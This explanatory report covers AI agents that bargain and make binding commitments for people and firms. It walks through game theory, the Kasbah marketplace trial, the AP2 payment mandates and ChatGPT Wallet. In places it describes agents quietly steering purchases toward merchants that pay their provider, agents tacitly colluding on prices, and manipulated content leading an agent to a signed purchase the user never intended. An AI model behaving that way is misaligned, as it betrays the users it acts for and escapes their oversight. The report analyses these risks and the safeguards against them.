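# Negotiation and binding commitments by AI agents in personal assistance, sales and trading

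## How software agents bargain and make commitments for people and firms

A negotiating agent is a program that buys, sells, bids or trades for a person or firm, called its principal. The other side of the deal is its counterparty, which may be a person, a firm or a firm's own agent. Such programs have bid in advertising auctions and placed stock-exchange orders for many years. More recently, developers have built agents on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and these agents can haggle over almost anything people can describe in words.

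In *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market among employees of the AI company Anthropic, two agents haggled over a used folding bicycle. The seller's agent asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. If the buyer had told her agent to pay at most $80 and the seller had told his to accept no less than $60, those limits would be their reservation prices. A reservation price is the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal.

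If a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay no more than $80, any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale. The total gain is $20 at any of these prices, but the price determines how it is divided. At $65, the buyer gains $15 and the seller gains $5. At $78, the buyer gains $2 and the seller gains $18.

After agreeing on $65, the buyer and seller still have to exchange the bicycle and the money. If they live in different cities, the seller could take the payment and ship nothing, or the buyer could take the bicycle and cancel the payment. The deal depends on commitment, a step that leaves a party worse off for backing out later or makes backing out impossible. Examples include a deposit, a signed contract, and an offer that a marketplace's software will execute as soon as the counterparty accepts it.

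### Why both sides may cheat on a deal they both want

If the buyer and the seller must act at the same time, without seeing what the other does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who both end up worse off when each looks after itself. The payoffs below (the buyer's first) come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize.

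| | Seller ships | Seller keeps the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer withholds payment** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller ships the bicycle, the buyer gets 3 by withholding payment and 2 by paying. If the seller keeps it, the buyer gets 1 by withholding and 0 by paying. So whatever the seller does, the buyer does better by withholding payment, and the seller likewise does better by keeping the bicycle. Both therefore cheat, or "defect", and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had kept to the deal.

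That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. If only the buyer switched to paying, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. The honest exchange is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by cheating.

Language models play the game much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with these same payoffs and told each to maximise its own points. The recent models defected nearly every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its games. This instruction encourages defection, but it's close to what most principals would tell a bargaining agent.

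A conditional commitment binds an agent to act in a certain way if the other side does, or commits to do, something specified. Suppose the seller's agent binds itself, in a way the buyer can check, to ship the bicycle if and only if the payment arrives. The buyer now gets 2 if she pays and 1 if she doesn't, so she pays. The condition is necessary because if the agent had bound itself to ship regardless, the buyer would have taken the bicycle, kept her money and gotten 3.

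Textbooks list among a corporation's privileges the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that a company no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its promises would be worth little. An AI agent with no power to bind its principal has the same problem, since its counterparty has no reason to ship goods before being paid.

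Repeated dealings also help parties escape the dilemma, because a party that cheats loses future trade. In *CoopEval*, the models recovered most of the lost cooperation once they could sign contracts with side payments or delegate their choice to a mediator. Side payments are transfers, agreed in advance, that depend on what each party does. A mediator is a third party that follows published rules and acts for those who delegate to it.

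Cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else. Two shops deciding whether to keep prices high or undercut each other can face these same four payoffs, and their customers gain when a promise to keep prices high fails.

### Winning a better share by giving up a choice

Commitment also affects who gets most of the $20. In Schelling's example, a man wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he won't go higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can prove that he won't pay it by showing the seller the bet, which leaves the seller to choose between taking $16,000 and keeping the house.

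Schelling meant this when he wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". In the bicycle sale, the buyer could give her agent a limit of $62 that nobody can raise before the seller's deadline. If the seller can verify that limit, he must choose between $62 and no sale. He accepts because $62 is above his reservation price of $60, and the buyer gets $18 of the $20.

Schelling described using a human agent as one of the main ways to commit to a bargaining position. In his example, a buyer acts for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Software looks like an even better fit, since a spending limit in code can be made unchangeable for a time. But the counterparty has to be able to see that the limit is fixed. An agent that merely writes "my user will not go above $62" has not committed its user to that limit, and a sensible seller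 will treat the statement as haggling.

The tactic can fail even when the commitment is real. The seller of the house might find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. The software version is even easier to defeat. If the buyer can raise the limit from her phone, the seller's agent can just reply that she should raise it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a commitment that is easy to reverse generally won't extract large concessions.

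The opposite failure is worse. If the buyer's agent commits to $62 at the same moment as the seller's agent commits to $78, there is no sale and the whole $20 is lost. Schelling imagined this happening by post, with letters that bind when signed but reach the other side days later, but two fast programs can do it within the same second.

Threats carry a similar danger. In the cases that interested Schelling, the threatener would rather not carry out the threat and commits to it only because he expects the other side to give way. If the threat fails, a person can look for an excuse to back down, but a program with no way to withdraw will carry it out, even if the threat was based on a mistaken estimate of what the counterparty wanted.

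Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. Formal theorists mostly took other approaches. According to Dutta (2023), economists usually model a drawn-out negotiation as either a series of alternating offers or a contest of reputations, and Schelling's struggle to commit first is a third approach.

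### From sharing tasks to haggling in prose

Computer scientists took up bargaining as a way for machines to share work. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a scheme in which a computer with a task announces it to the others, those with spare capacity send bids, and the first computer awards the job to the most suitable bidder. One of Smith's simulations used this to match sensors with processors in a network that mapped vehicle traffic. Unlike traders in a market, the machines were all working on one shared problem, so there was no reason for one to mislead another.

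Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin dropped that assumption in their book *Rules of Encounter* and the article *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, both from 1994. Their agents come from rival designers and help one another only when they benefit from it themselves. No one can program all of them to behave well, so designers can only choose the rules under which the agents meet. Rosenschein and Zlotkin judged rules by criteria including efficiency (no other deal would help one side without hurting another), stability (no agent gains by departing from its strategy) and simplicity. Rosenschein's group at Hebrew University also brought another of Schelling's ideas, the focal point, into AI. A focal point is an outcome, such as a round number, on which two parties can converge without discussing it.

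In 1996, ordinary people could try such agents in the Kasbah marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and the agent lowered its asking price along a fixed curve as the deadline approached. Buying agents raised their offers in the same way, up to a highest acceptable price. *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, includes the log of one sale, in which the seller's price was falling from 100 towards 50 and the buyer's was rising from 70 towards 110. The agents agreed on 79. Under the buyer's settings, her agent would have paid about 83 at that moment, but the seller's agent named its price without first asking what the buyer's agent would offer.

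The first large trial took place on October 30, 1996, at a symposium of MIT's Media Laboratory. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that 171 people created 625 agents in six hours, and that 510 of those agents made deals. Each agent followed one of three price curves. It could only ask for another agent's current price or make an offer, which bound both sides if the other agent answered "yes". The designers kept the agents simple because early tests suggested that people disliked handing a purchase to a program whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

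Language models removed those restrictions. The agents in Anthropic's market found trading partners, made offers and countered them in plain English, with no preset protocol and no human approving the deals. This is far more flexible, but in Kasbah only one form of message could bind anybody, and it's much less clear whether an agent that writes "I could probably do $65" has made an offer.

### Four kinds of agent compared

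An agent's mistakes matter more when it acts too fast for anyone to step in and when nobody can undo the result. The main kinds of agent differ greatly on both counts. An autobidder, in the third row, is software that bids in many auctions to meet an advertiser's goal and budget.

| Agent | Principal | What it commits | Typical speed | Can the principal undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | A consumer | A payment, a booking, an item for sale | Seconds to minutes | Often, through returns or cancellation terms, though some tickets and private sales are final |
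| Sales or procurement agent | A firm | Price, quantity, delivery dates and other contract terms | Minutes to weeks | Rarely, unless the contract allows it or the counterparty agrees |
| Autobidder | An advertiser | Part of an advertising budget in each auction | A fraction of a second | Not for ads that have already run; the advertiser can change the goal or budget for later auctions |
| Trading program | A bank, fund or trading firm | Orders to buy or sell shares and other assets | Down to millionths of a second | Open orders, usually; completed trades, hardly ever, apart from obvious errors that an exchange agrees to cancel |

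In the first two rows, a person can approve a deal before it becomes final, if approval is worth the delay. In the last two, there is no time to ask, so the principal's main decision is made beforehand, when setting the program's goals and limits. The size of each commitment also matters. One bad advertising bid may waste a few cents, so an autobidder's errors become costly when repeated, whereas a trading program can lose a great deal on one order.

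### What a deployer has to decide

Anyone who uses such an agent has six decisions to make. Nearly all of them came up within a single day during the Kasbah trial.

The first question is what an agent may agree to, and up to what amount. Kasbah's users set a price limit for each agent, but some still bought more than they could pay for because nothing capped the total spending of a person's agents. A more recent answer to this problem is the mandate, a signed record of what a principal allows an agent to buy or pay, and within what limits.

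Offers in Kasbah were binding, and prices changed over time along a curve the user chose, so the choice of curve affected what buyers paid. For a mug, buyers who chose the "anxious" curve paid about 45 on average, and those who chose the "frugal" one paid about 25.

The deployer then has to test whether the agent bargains well, which is difficult. In an experiment by Chavez and colleagues, frugal agents should have closed fewer deals than anxious ones. They did for mugs, but they closed more for most other goods. Users had adjusted or deleted their agents throughout the day, 6.5 times on average, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of users' changes.

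The fourth decision is about enforcement, or what happens when someone fails to deliver. The organisers ran a transaction centre with spare goods and money, which completed a deal whenever only one party turned up. Most markets have no such centre, and neither would a longer trial across MIT, where the researchers planned to let users report people who backed out.

Kasbah's agents were "bound" only in the sense that the software treated the deal as closed, and they traded in play money, which the organisers chose in case something went wrong. With real money, the deployer needs to know whether a court would hold the principal to what the agent agreed. Whether software can be an "agent" in the narrower legal sense, meaning someone with the power to bind another, is a separate question.

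Agents can also affect the market as a whole in ways that no single user sees when setting one up. During the Kasbah trial, somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch. People rushed to change the prices in their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches plunged until people learned that the rumour was false. Kasbah's agents couldn't react to the market by themselves, but agents that can may spread such a shock before any person has heard the rumour. If they work for competing sellers, they may also collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without anyone having agreed to it.

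## Setting what an assistant may agree to and spend

Anyone who hands shopping to an AI assistant first has to decide how much it may do without asking. The user can approve each purchase, approve limits in advance, or let the assistant buy whatever it judges useful.

As Ortutay and Sweet report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026), Visa's product chief Jack Forestell gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. If she approves each purchase, the assistant finds a pair for $129 and waits for her to confirm. If she has approved the limit in advance, it buys the $129 pair by itself but can't buy a $160 pair. If she has given it open discretion, it might order headphones when her old pair breaks, even if she never mentioned them.

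### Three levels of authority

Having the user approve each purchase gives the best protection against fraud, because a thief who takes over the assistant still can't pay without her face or fingerprint. She can also catch any error visible at checkout, such as the wrong size. But she has to be available. If the assistant finds a cheap fare at three in the morning, the fare may be gone by the time she wakes up.

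Limits approved in advance remove the wait for approval and cap the loss from a mistake or theft. But they have to cover total spending, which the price limits in the Kasbah trial didn't. Nobody sees a mistake the assistant makes within the limits before the money leaves.

A spending limit also doesn't specify what the money is for. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay under a company card's limit and still exceed its authority to purchase. If a firm gives its agent $500 for printer paper, the limit alone won't stop the agent from buying a $300 chair. Financial technology firms are now designing cards for different kinds of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget.

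Open discretion is the most convenient option, and it suits needs the user can't foresee. But a run of bad purchases can cost her everything the card or account allows. Fraud is also harder to spot, since her bank has no stated limit to compare a strange purchase with.

Most shoppers seem unwilling to let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even within limits they set in advance. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide. Only 7% would let an assistant buy without approval under conditions set beforehand, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Clothes may be a hard case because people enjoy choosing them, and shoppers might feel differently about routine purchases such as dishwasher tablets.

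A user can give an assistant different amounts of authority for different kinds of purchases. She could set a monthly limit for groceries and still insist on approving every flight. The choice should depend on how much she could lose on a purchase and whether she could undo it.

### How AP2 turns limits into something others can check

A limit typed into a chat works only if the assistant remembers and obeys it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, instead puts the limit in a mandate that the merchant and the payment companies check before any money moves. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group that is developing it further.

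AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each has an open and a closed form. According to the project's overview, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open mandate records the user's limits before the agent has settled on anything, while a closed mandate authorises one finished basket at a final price.

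The specification for version 0.2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles.

| Role | Main task | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket, drafts and presents the mandates | Nothing on which the others rely |
| Trusted surface, such as an approval screen on a phone | Shows the user a mandate and obtains her signature | That she has seen the content and consents |
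| Merchant | Signs the basket and completes the sale | That the checkout mandate matches the basket and that the basket meets her limits on what to buy |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a means of payment for this purchase | That the payment meets her limits on paying |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment | That the means of payment is valid for this particular checkout |

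One company may play several or all of these roles. A language model may handle messages for the merchant or the payment companies, but never for the trusted surface. All the checks have to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, so the shopping agent can't get a $5,200 payment past a $5,000 limit, however persuasive its messages are.

With the user present, a purchase goes as follows:

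1. The agent fills a basket at the merchant's shop, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. Software computes a hash of that signed record. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint: changing a single digit of the price would produce a different one.
3. The agent chooses one of the user's payment methods and drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both containing the hash.
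4. The trusted surface shows the user what she would be agreeing to, and she approves it.
5. The agent sends the signed payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the basket it signed and has its processor take the payment.
7. The merchant and the payment side each return a signed receipt.

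The shared hash ties both mandates to one checkout. If the user approves $480 for two hotel nights, nobody can use that approval to pay for a different basket, because the hashes wouldn't match.

If the user will be absent during the purchase, she gives her approval before the agent shops. No basket exists yet, so the trusted surface shows her the open mandates, which contain her limits, and she approves those. The agent then shops, has the merchant sign a basket, and signs the closed mandates itself.

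The merchant and the credential provider need to know that this agent had her permission. The agent therefore holds a pair of matching digital keys, one private and one public, and her open mandates contain the public key. The agent signs with its private key and presents the open and closed mandates together. The merchant and the credential provider use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the agent she authorised, then check the purchase against her limits. Someone who copied her open mandate couldn't spend with it without the agent's private key.

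Open mandates also expire. The specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, since a permission to book flights is dangerous if it remains valid after the family's plans have changed. The specification also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, to keep it from approving several baskets under one permission.

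The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to check, which protects the user's bargaining position as well as their privacy. A travel company that knew a family would pay up to $5,000 could set its price close to that amount. In AP2, the budget belongs in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't normally receive. The agent also presents its mandates only after the merchant has signed a price. This protection is weaker if the merchant is also the credential provider.

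An AP2 limit wouldn't work as a bargaining commitment like the one Schelling's house buyer makes, because it restrains only the agent. The user can sign a new mandate with a higher limit whenever she likes.

### Writing a family trip as a mandate

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, describes how a trip could go wrong without breaking any spending limit. A user asks an agent to plan a family vacation for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

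A more detailed mandate would have prevented much of this. Suppose the family wants to travel from July 10 to July 17, 2027.

| Wish | Limit in the mandate | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $5,000 | All payments together come to no more than $5,000, from one named card | Credential provider |
| Travel in that week | Flight out on July 10 and back on July 17, with a room for the seven nights between | Airline and hotel |
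| Be able to cancel | Full refund to the card for any cancellation before July 1 | Airline and hotel |
| Bring luggage | Price includes one checked bag per person | Airline |
| Stay near the beach | Hotel no more than 1 kilometre from the beach | Hotel, if its data include the distance |
| Stay somewhere pleasant | None | Nobody |

AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, so an airline and a shopping agent could agree on one for checked bags. Each new kind needs a unique name, a data format and an algorithm for deciding whether a purchase complies. A requirement that a hotel be "pleasant" can't be a limit because nobody can write that algorithm for it. The user could instead require a guest rating of at least 8 out of 10, which software can check, but many well-rated hotels would be wrong for a family with small children.

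Wording matters even for requests that look simple. If a user asked for a refundable fare, the airline's software would determine which fares qualify, and some airlines might include fares that they refund only in vouchers. Asking for a "full refund to the card for any cancellation before July 1" would make the assistant less likely to buy one of those.

The $5,000 total is hard to enforce because the trip involves at least two merchants. If the flights cost $2,700, the hotel can't tell that only $2,300 remains. The credential provider can add up both payments if they go through the same provider. But if the agent could use two cards from different providers, each provider might see a sum well under $5,000. In *Beyond the Mandate*, security researchers Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) therefore treat running totals as a requirement. They say an open mandate should cover several purchases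 only if its terms permit reuse and every cumulative limit still holds.

Wagman wants mandates to include conditions under which the agent must come back to the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The refund limit in the table is one such condition. A nonrefundable fare falls outside the open mandate, so the airline's software should refuse it. The agent can then buy it only if the user approves the exact basket, as in the flow with the user present. The same applies if the flights cost $2,700 and the best hotel costs $2,500, for a total of $5,200.

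Other reasons to ask depend on the agent's judgement. It may find a charming hotel 900 metres from the beach and a drab one right on the sand, both within every limit. An instruction to "ask if in doubt" helps only if the agent realises it should be in doubt. The family would do better to let the agent book the flights, where the limits cover nearly everything the family cares about, and to ask it for a shortlist of three hotels.

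With these limits in place, the merchants' software would have stopped the wrong weekend, the nonrefundable fares and the missing bags. It would have stopped the distant hotel only if the limits had included a maximum distance. The agent drafts the mandate from what the user tells it. If it writes the wrong week, July 17 to July 24, and she doesn't notice on the approval screen, all the later checks will enforce those dates.

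### What the signature proves

If the trip goes wrong anyway, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of which limits or basket the user approved, which agent acted, what the merchant offered and whether anyone altered the records afterwards. They don't show that the agent understood her or chose well within her limits. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove that the agent was free of outside incentives.

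AP2 accepts mandates signed with either the user's own credential or a trusted agent provider's key. In the second case, the evidence of consent is indirect, because the merchant relies on the provider's assurance that the user agreed.

Aviv and colleagues found that a validly signed purchase can still differ from what the user intended if someone has manipulated what the agent read before authorisation. They demonstrated this on test systems they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. Their results show that this can happen, but can't be used to estimate how often it would happen to shoppers.

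Card companies are preparing for the same gap. Forestell said Visa would still settle disputes by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The new difficulty is a purchase for which both answers are yes but "something happened in the middle", so Visa is changing the data it collects with each payment. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record documents who authorised an agent and what it was allowed to buy. When *Fortune* asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside those instructions, Mastercard pointed to this record and didn't name anyone.

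### From confirming each purchase to spending caps

Visa announced its plan for ChatGPT on June 10, 2026. Users would be able to cap spending, restrict the assistant to certain merchants and specify when it needs approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, Visa and OpenAI didn't yet know exactly what users would see.

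The product that followed, ChatGPT Wallet, was more cautious. OpenAI launched it on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a user approves an agent's purchases. The user adds a card to Wallet once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Wallet records what she allowed, and the card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

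OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories or time periods they approve beforehand, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI had extended access to eligible US Plus subscribers with American Express cards, who still confirm each purchase.

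Since September 2026, Mastercard cardholders have been able to give an agent a virtual card and let it buy online without asking for approval each time. They can set limits in advance on its spending and retailers, or switch approval back on. Visa has a separate wallet for AI agents, Visa CLI, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports a new version of it in late November.

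The user's permission isn't always enough, because the seller also has to accept the agent. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site. In the week of Wallet's launch, United Airlines announced that it would also restrict them, including those that come through travel agencies. So the family's agent might have a valid mandate but still be unable to book the most convenient flight. OpenAI also warns that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases because an agent made them.

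### Whether people keep reading what they approve

Asking the user to approve every purchase protects against errors only as long as the user reads what is on the screen. Forestell expects people to approve most purchases at first. But he asked his audience to imagine doing this a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

Wagman goes further and argues that requiring approval for every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that always needs approval only speeds up checkout. These are predictions by people with a stake in agent payments, not measurements of how shoppers behave. Wallet is only weeks old, so it's too early to tell whether its users will keep reading the approval requests.

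A rough calculation suggests why users might stop reading approval screens. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases, ten of them contain a $30 mistake, and each screen takes 20 seconds to read properly, then reading every screen takes about five and a half hours and saves $300. A user who approves every purchase but reads only one screen in five will catch about two of the mistakes and save $60.

The main argument for approval thresholds is that they direct a user's attention to the purchases that could hurt her most. If an assistant asks her only about purchases over $200, and there are 30 of those, reviewing them takes her ten minutes. A threshold based on price alone would miss a $90 subscription that renews every month, so the approval rule should also cover anything recurring or nonrefundable.

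Even if fatigue has led the user to stop reading what she approves, a thief still can't supply her fingerprint. But the fingerprint shows only that she was there, yet each approval is recorded as her agreement to that exact basket. A user who approves everything by habit may therefore find it harder to dispute a mistake than one who never saw the basket.

The screen could highlight any differences between the basket and the user's earlier limits. A user would notice "return flight is one day later than you asked" much more easily than they would find the date in a full itinerary. The agent shouldn't write that warning itself, because an agent that misunderstood the dates would miss the discrepancy. Ordinary software could make the comparison instead.

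### Whose interests the assistant serves

Limits and approvals also do little to stop an assistant from favouring merchants who pay its provider. If two hotels satisfy the family's mandate, the agent can pick the one that earns its provider a fee, and every check will pass. Requiring the user to approve the purchase doesn't help much, since the user sees only the hotel the agent chose.

OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, but its earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each transaction. When the feature launched, VentureBeat reported that the fee did not influence search rankings in ChatGPT. Merchants considered the fee too high, and OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026.

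A 4% fee would earn the provider $84 on a $2,100 hotel, and nothing if the family stayed at a hotel that paid no fee. Even if every merchant paid the same rate, the provider would still have an incentive to favor higher spending. It would earn $200 if the agent spent the whole $5,000, but $160 if the agent saved the family $1,000 by finding an equally good trip for $4,000.

Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty, modelled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers, who must disclose conflicts and act in their clients' best interest. For shopping agents, she wants enforceable standards on whose interests they serve and how they disclose paid influence, and independent checks that they follow the user's mandate.

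Disclosure is the easier part to put into practice, but people can easily ignore a notice that "we may earn a commission" once they have seen it on many purchases. Independent checks would be more useful. An auditor could give an agent the same request many times, change only which hotels pay a fee, and see whether its choices change. A single booking at a hotel that pays would prove little, because that hotel might have been the best option, but a consistent shift towards paying hotels would be hard to explain by anything other than the fees.

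## Choosing the procedure by which agents reach a price

A mandate limits what an agent may agree to, but two agents with limits still need a way to reach a price. In the bicycle sale, where the limits are $60 and $80, the procedure affects who gets most of the $20 gain and sometimes whether a sale happens.

Five procedures are common. With a fixed price, a marketplace or an earlier contract sets the price, and each side accepts or refuses it. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, one side names a price and the other accepts it or walks away, as when a shop puts a price tag on its goods. In alternating offers, the two sides take turns proposing prices until one accepts. With sealed bids, both sides name a price in secret, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In free conversation, the agents write what they like and mix offers with questions, arguments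 and bluffs.

| Procedure | What it reveals | Who tends to gain | Time | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Only whether each side accepts | Whichever side the price happens to favour | One step | Standard goods with a well-known market price |
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer | A hint of the proposer's limit, and a yes or no from the other side | The proposer | One step | When the user's agent can make the offer and credibly refuse to improve it |
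| Alternating offers | A little about both limits with each refusal or concession | The more patient side | Several rounds | Larger single deals where waiting is cheap |
| Sealed bids | After a sale, each side can work out the other's bid from the price | Neither, if they are in similar positions | One step | When neither side wants to name a price first and someone neutral can collect the bids |
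| Free conversation | Potentially anything the agent knows | The side that gives away less | Seconds to weeks | Deals with several terms to settle, such as quantity and delivery date |

### Why patience pays in alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives the standard analysis of alternating offers. In its model, two parties divide a pie of size 1, and delay makes the pie less valuable to both. If a party's patience is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to it now. The first proposer's patience is d1, the other party's is d2, and both parties know both numbers.

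Let x be the share the first party keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share the second party keeps whenever it proposes.

1. If the second party refuses an offer, it proposes next and keeps y, which is worth d2·y to it now. It will therefore accept d2·y today, and the first party has no reason to offer more. So x = 1 − d2·y.
2. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives y = 1 − d1·x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, so x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

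If both parties have a patience of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the second party's patience is 0.95, the first proposer gets 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. If the seller's agent opens in the bicycle sale, the price is $70.53 with equal patience and $66.90 with the more patient buyer. The buyer would gain more from being slightly more patient than from moving first.

A party could try to do better by announcing that it will never take less than 70%. But if waiting a round reduces the value of a deal to it by 10%, it would be better off accepting 69% today than 70% tomorrow, so the other side should ignore the announcement. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that ruling out such empty threats leaves only one possible division between two bargainers. With three or more bargainers, many divisions can be equilibria.

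Patience still matters when programs exchange offers within seconds, although the advantage of going first disappears because neither side loses much between rounds. If rounds are very short and one side loses value twice as fast as the other, the formula gives that side about a third of the pie. An agent that has to book before a fare expires is therefore in a weak position however quickly it makes offers, and it shouldn't mention the deadline.

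The outcome also depends on the form of the delay cost. Rubinstein also considered parties that pay a fixed cost for each round. In that case, the first proposer gets everything being divided if its cost is lower than the other side's, even by a cent.

The advantage can pass from the first mover to the second when both parties commit to a share before each round. In the model in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), these commitments are visible and carry a small cost that rises with the share. With a patience of 0.9 on both sides and very small commitment costs, the first proposer would get about 47% in a long negotiation, compared with 53% without commitment.

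### Why some worthwhile deals fail

In Rubinstein's model the first offer is accepted at once, because both sides know exactly how much there is to divide. Real buyers and sellers usually don't know each other's reservation prices, and they have a reason to misstate their own. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this makes some lost deals unavoidable. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

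- One seller and one buyer may trade a single item, and both care only about their average gain in money.
- Each knows their own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are independent.
- Each valuation can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

No procedure can then guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, if both sides pursue their own interests.

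The conditions matter because a fixed price can capture every gain from trade in some other cases. If everyone knew that sellers' limits were below $50 and buyers' limits were above $60, a price of $55 would do so. A fixed price can also work when only a few valuations are possible. If the seller's limit is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a price of $2 produces a sale exactly when there should be one.

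Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed sealed bids when both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If a buyer with a limit of $80 bids $79 instead of $80, she cuts the price by 50 cents whenever there is a sale, and she misses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing. So she bids less than her limit, and the seller asks for more than his. In the equilibrium they found, the seller asks for two-thirds of his limit plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of hers plus $8.33.

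With the bicycle limits of $60 and $80, the seller asks for $65 and the buyer bids $61.67, so there's no sale and the possible $20 gain is lost. The two agents trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. On a scale from 0 to 1, where this gap is 1/4, the average gain per pair is 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. The share is this high even though 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, because the sales that fail are the ones with the smallest gains.

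The same example allows a comparison with the one-step procedures. The averages below count pairs that don't trade as zero.

| Procedure | Share of pairs that trade | Average total gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale happens | 50% | $16.67 | Depends on prices | Depends on prices |
| Sealed bids | 28% | $14.06 | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Fixed price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
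| Seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer | 25% | $12.50 | $8.33 | $4.17 |

The seller earns more by making a single final offer than by using the procedure that is best for the pair, even though more sales fail. A seller with a limit of $60 would ask for $80. A buyer with a limit of $79 would then refuse, and the two would lose a joint gain of $19. The seller must also be able to keep from offering $75 afterwards, since a buyer who expects a second offer will refuse the first.

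Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can improve on the $14.06 from sealed bids in this example. Better bargaining agents therefore can't recover the remaining $2.61 if both sides' limits stay private and each agent serves only its own principal. Even two perfect bargainers would sometimes fail to complete a sale that both sides wanted. An agent can still win its principal a larger share, and clumsy agents can lose more than the $2.61.

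A scheme could give both sides a reason to be honest by charging the buyer the seller's stated limit and paying the seller the buyer's stated limit, so that no one's own statement affects their price. In the bicycle sale, the buyer would pay $60, the seller would receive $80, and someone else would have to supply the $20 difference. Across all pairs in the example, the smallest subsidy that keeps both sides honest averages $16.67, which equals the average value of the trades.

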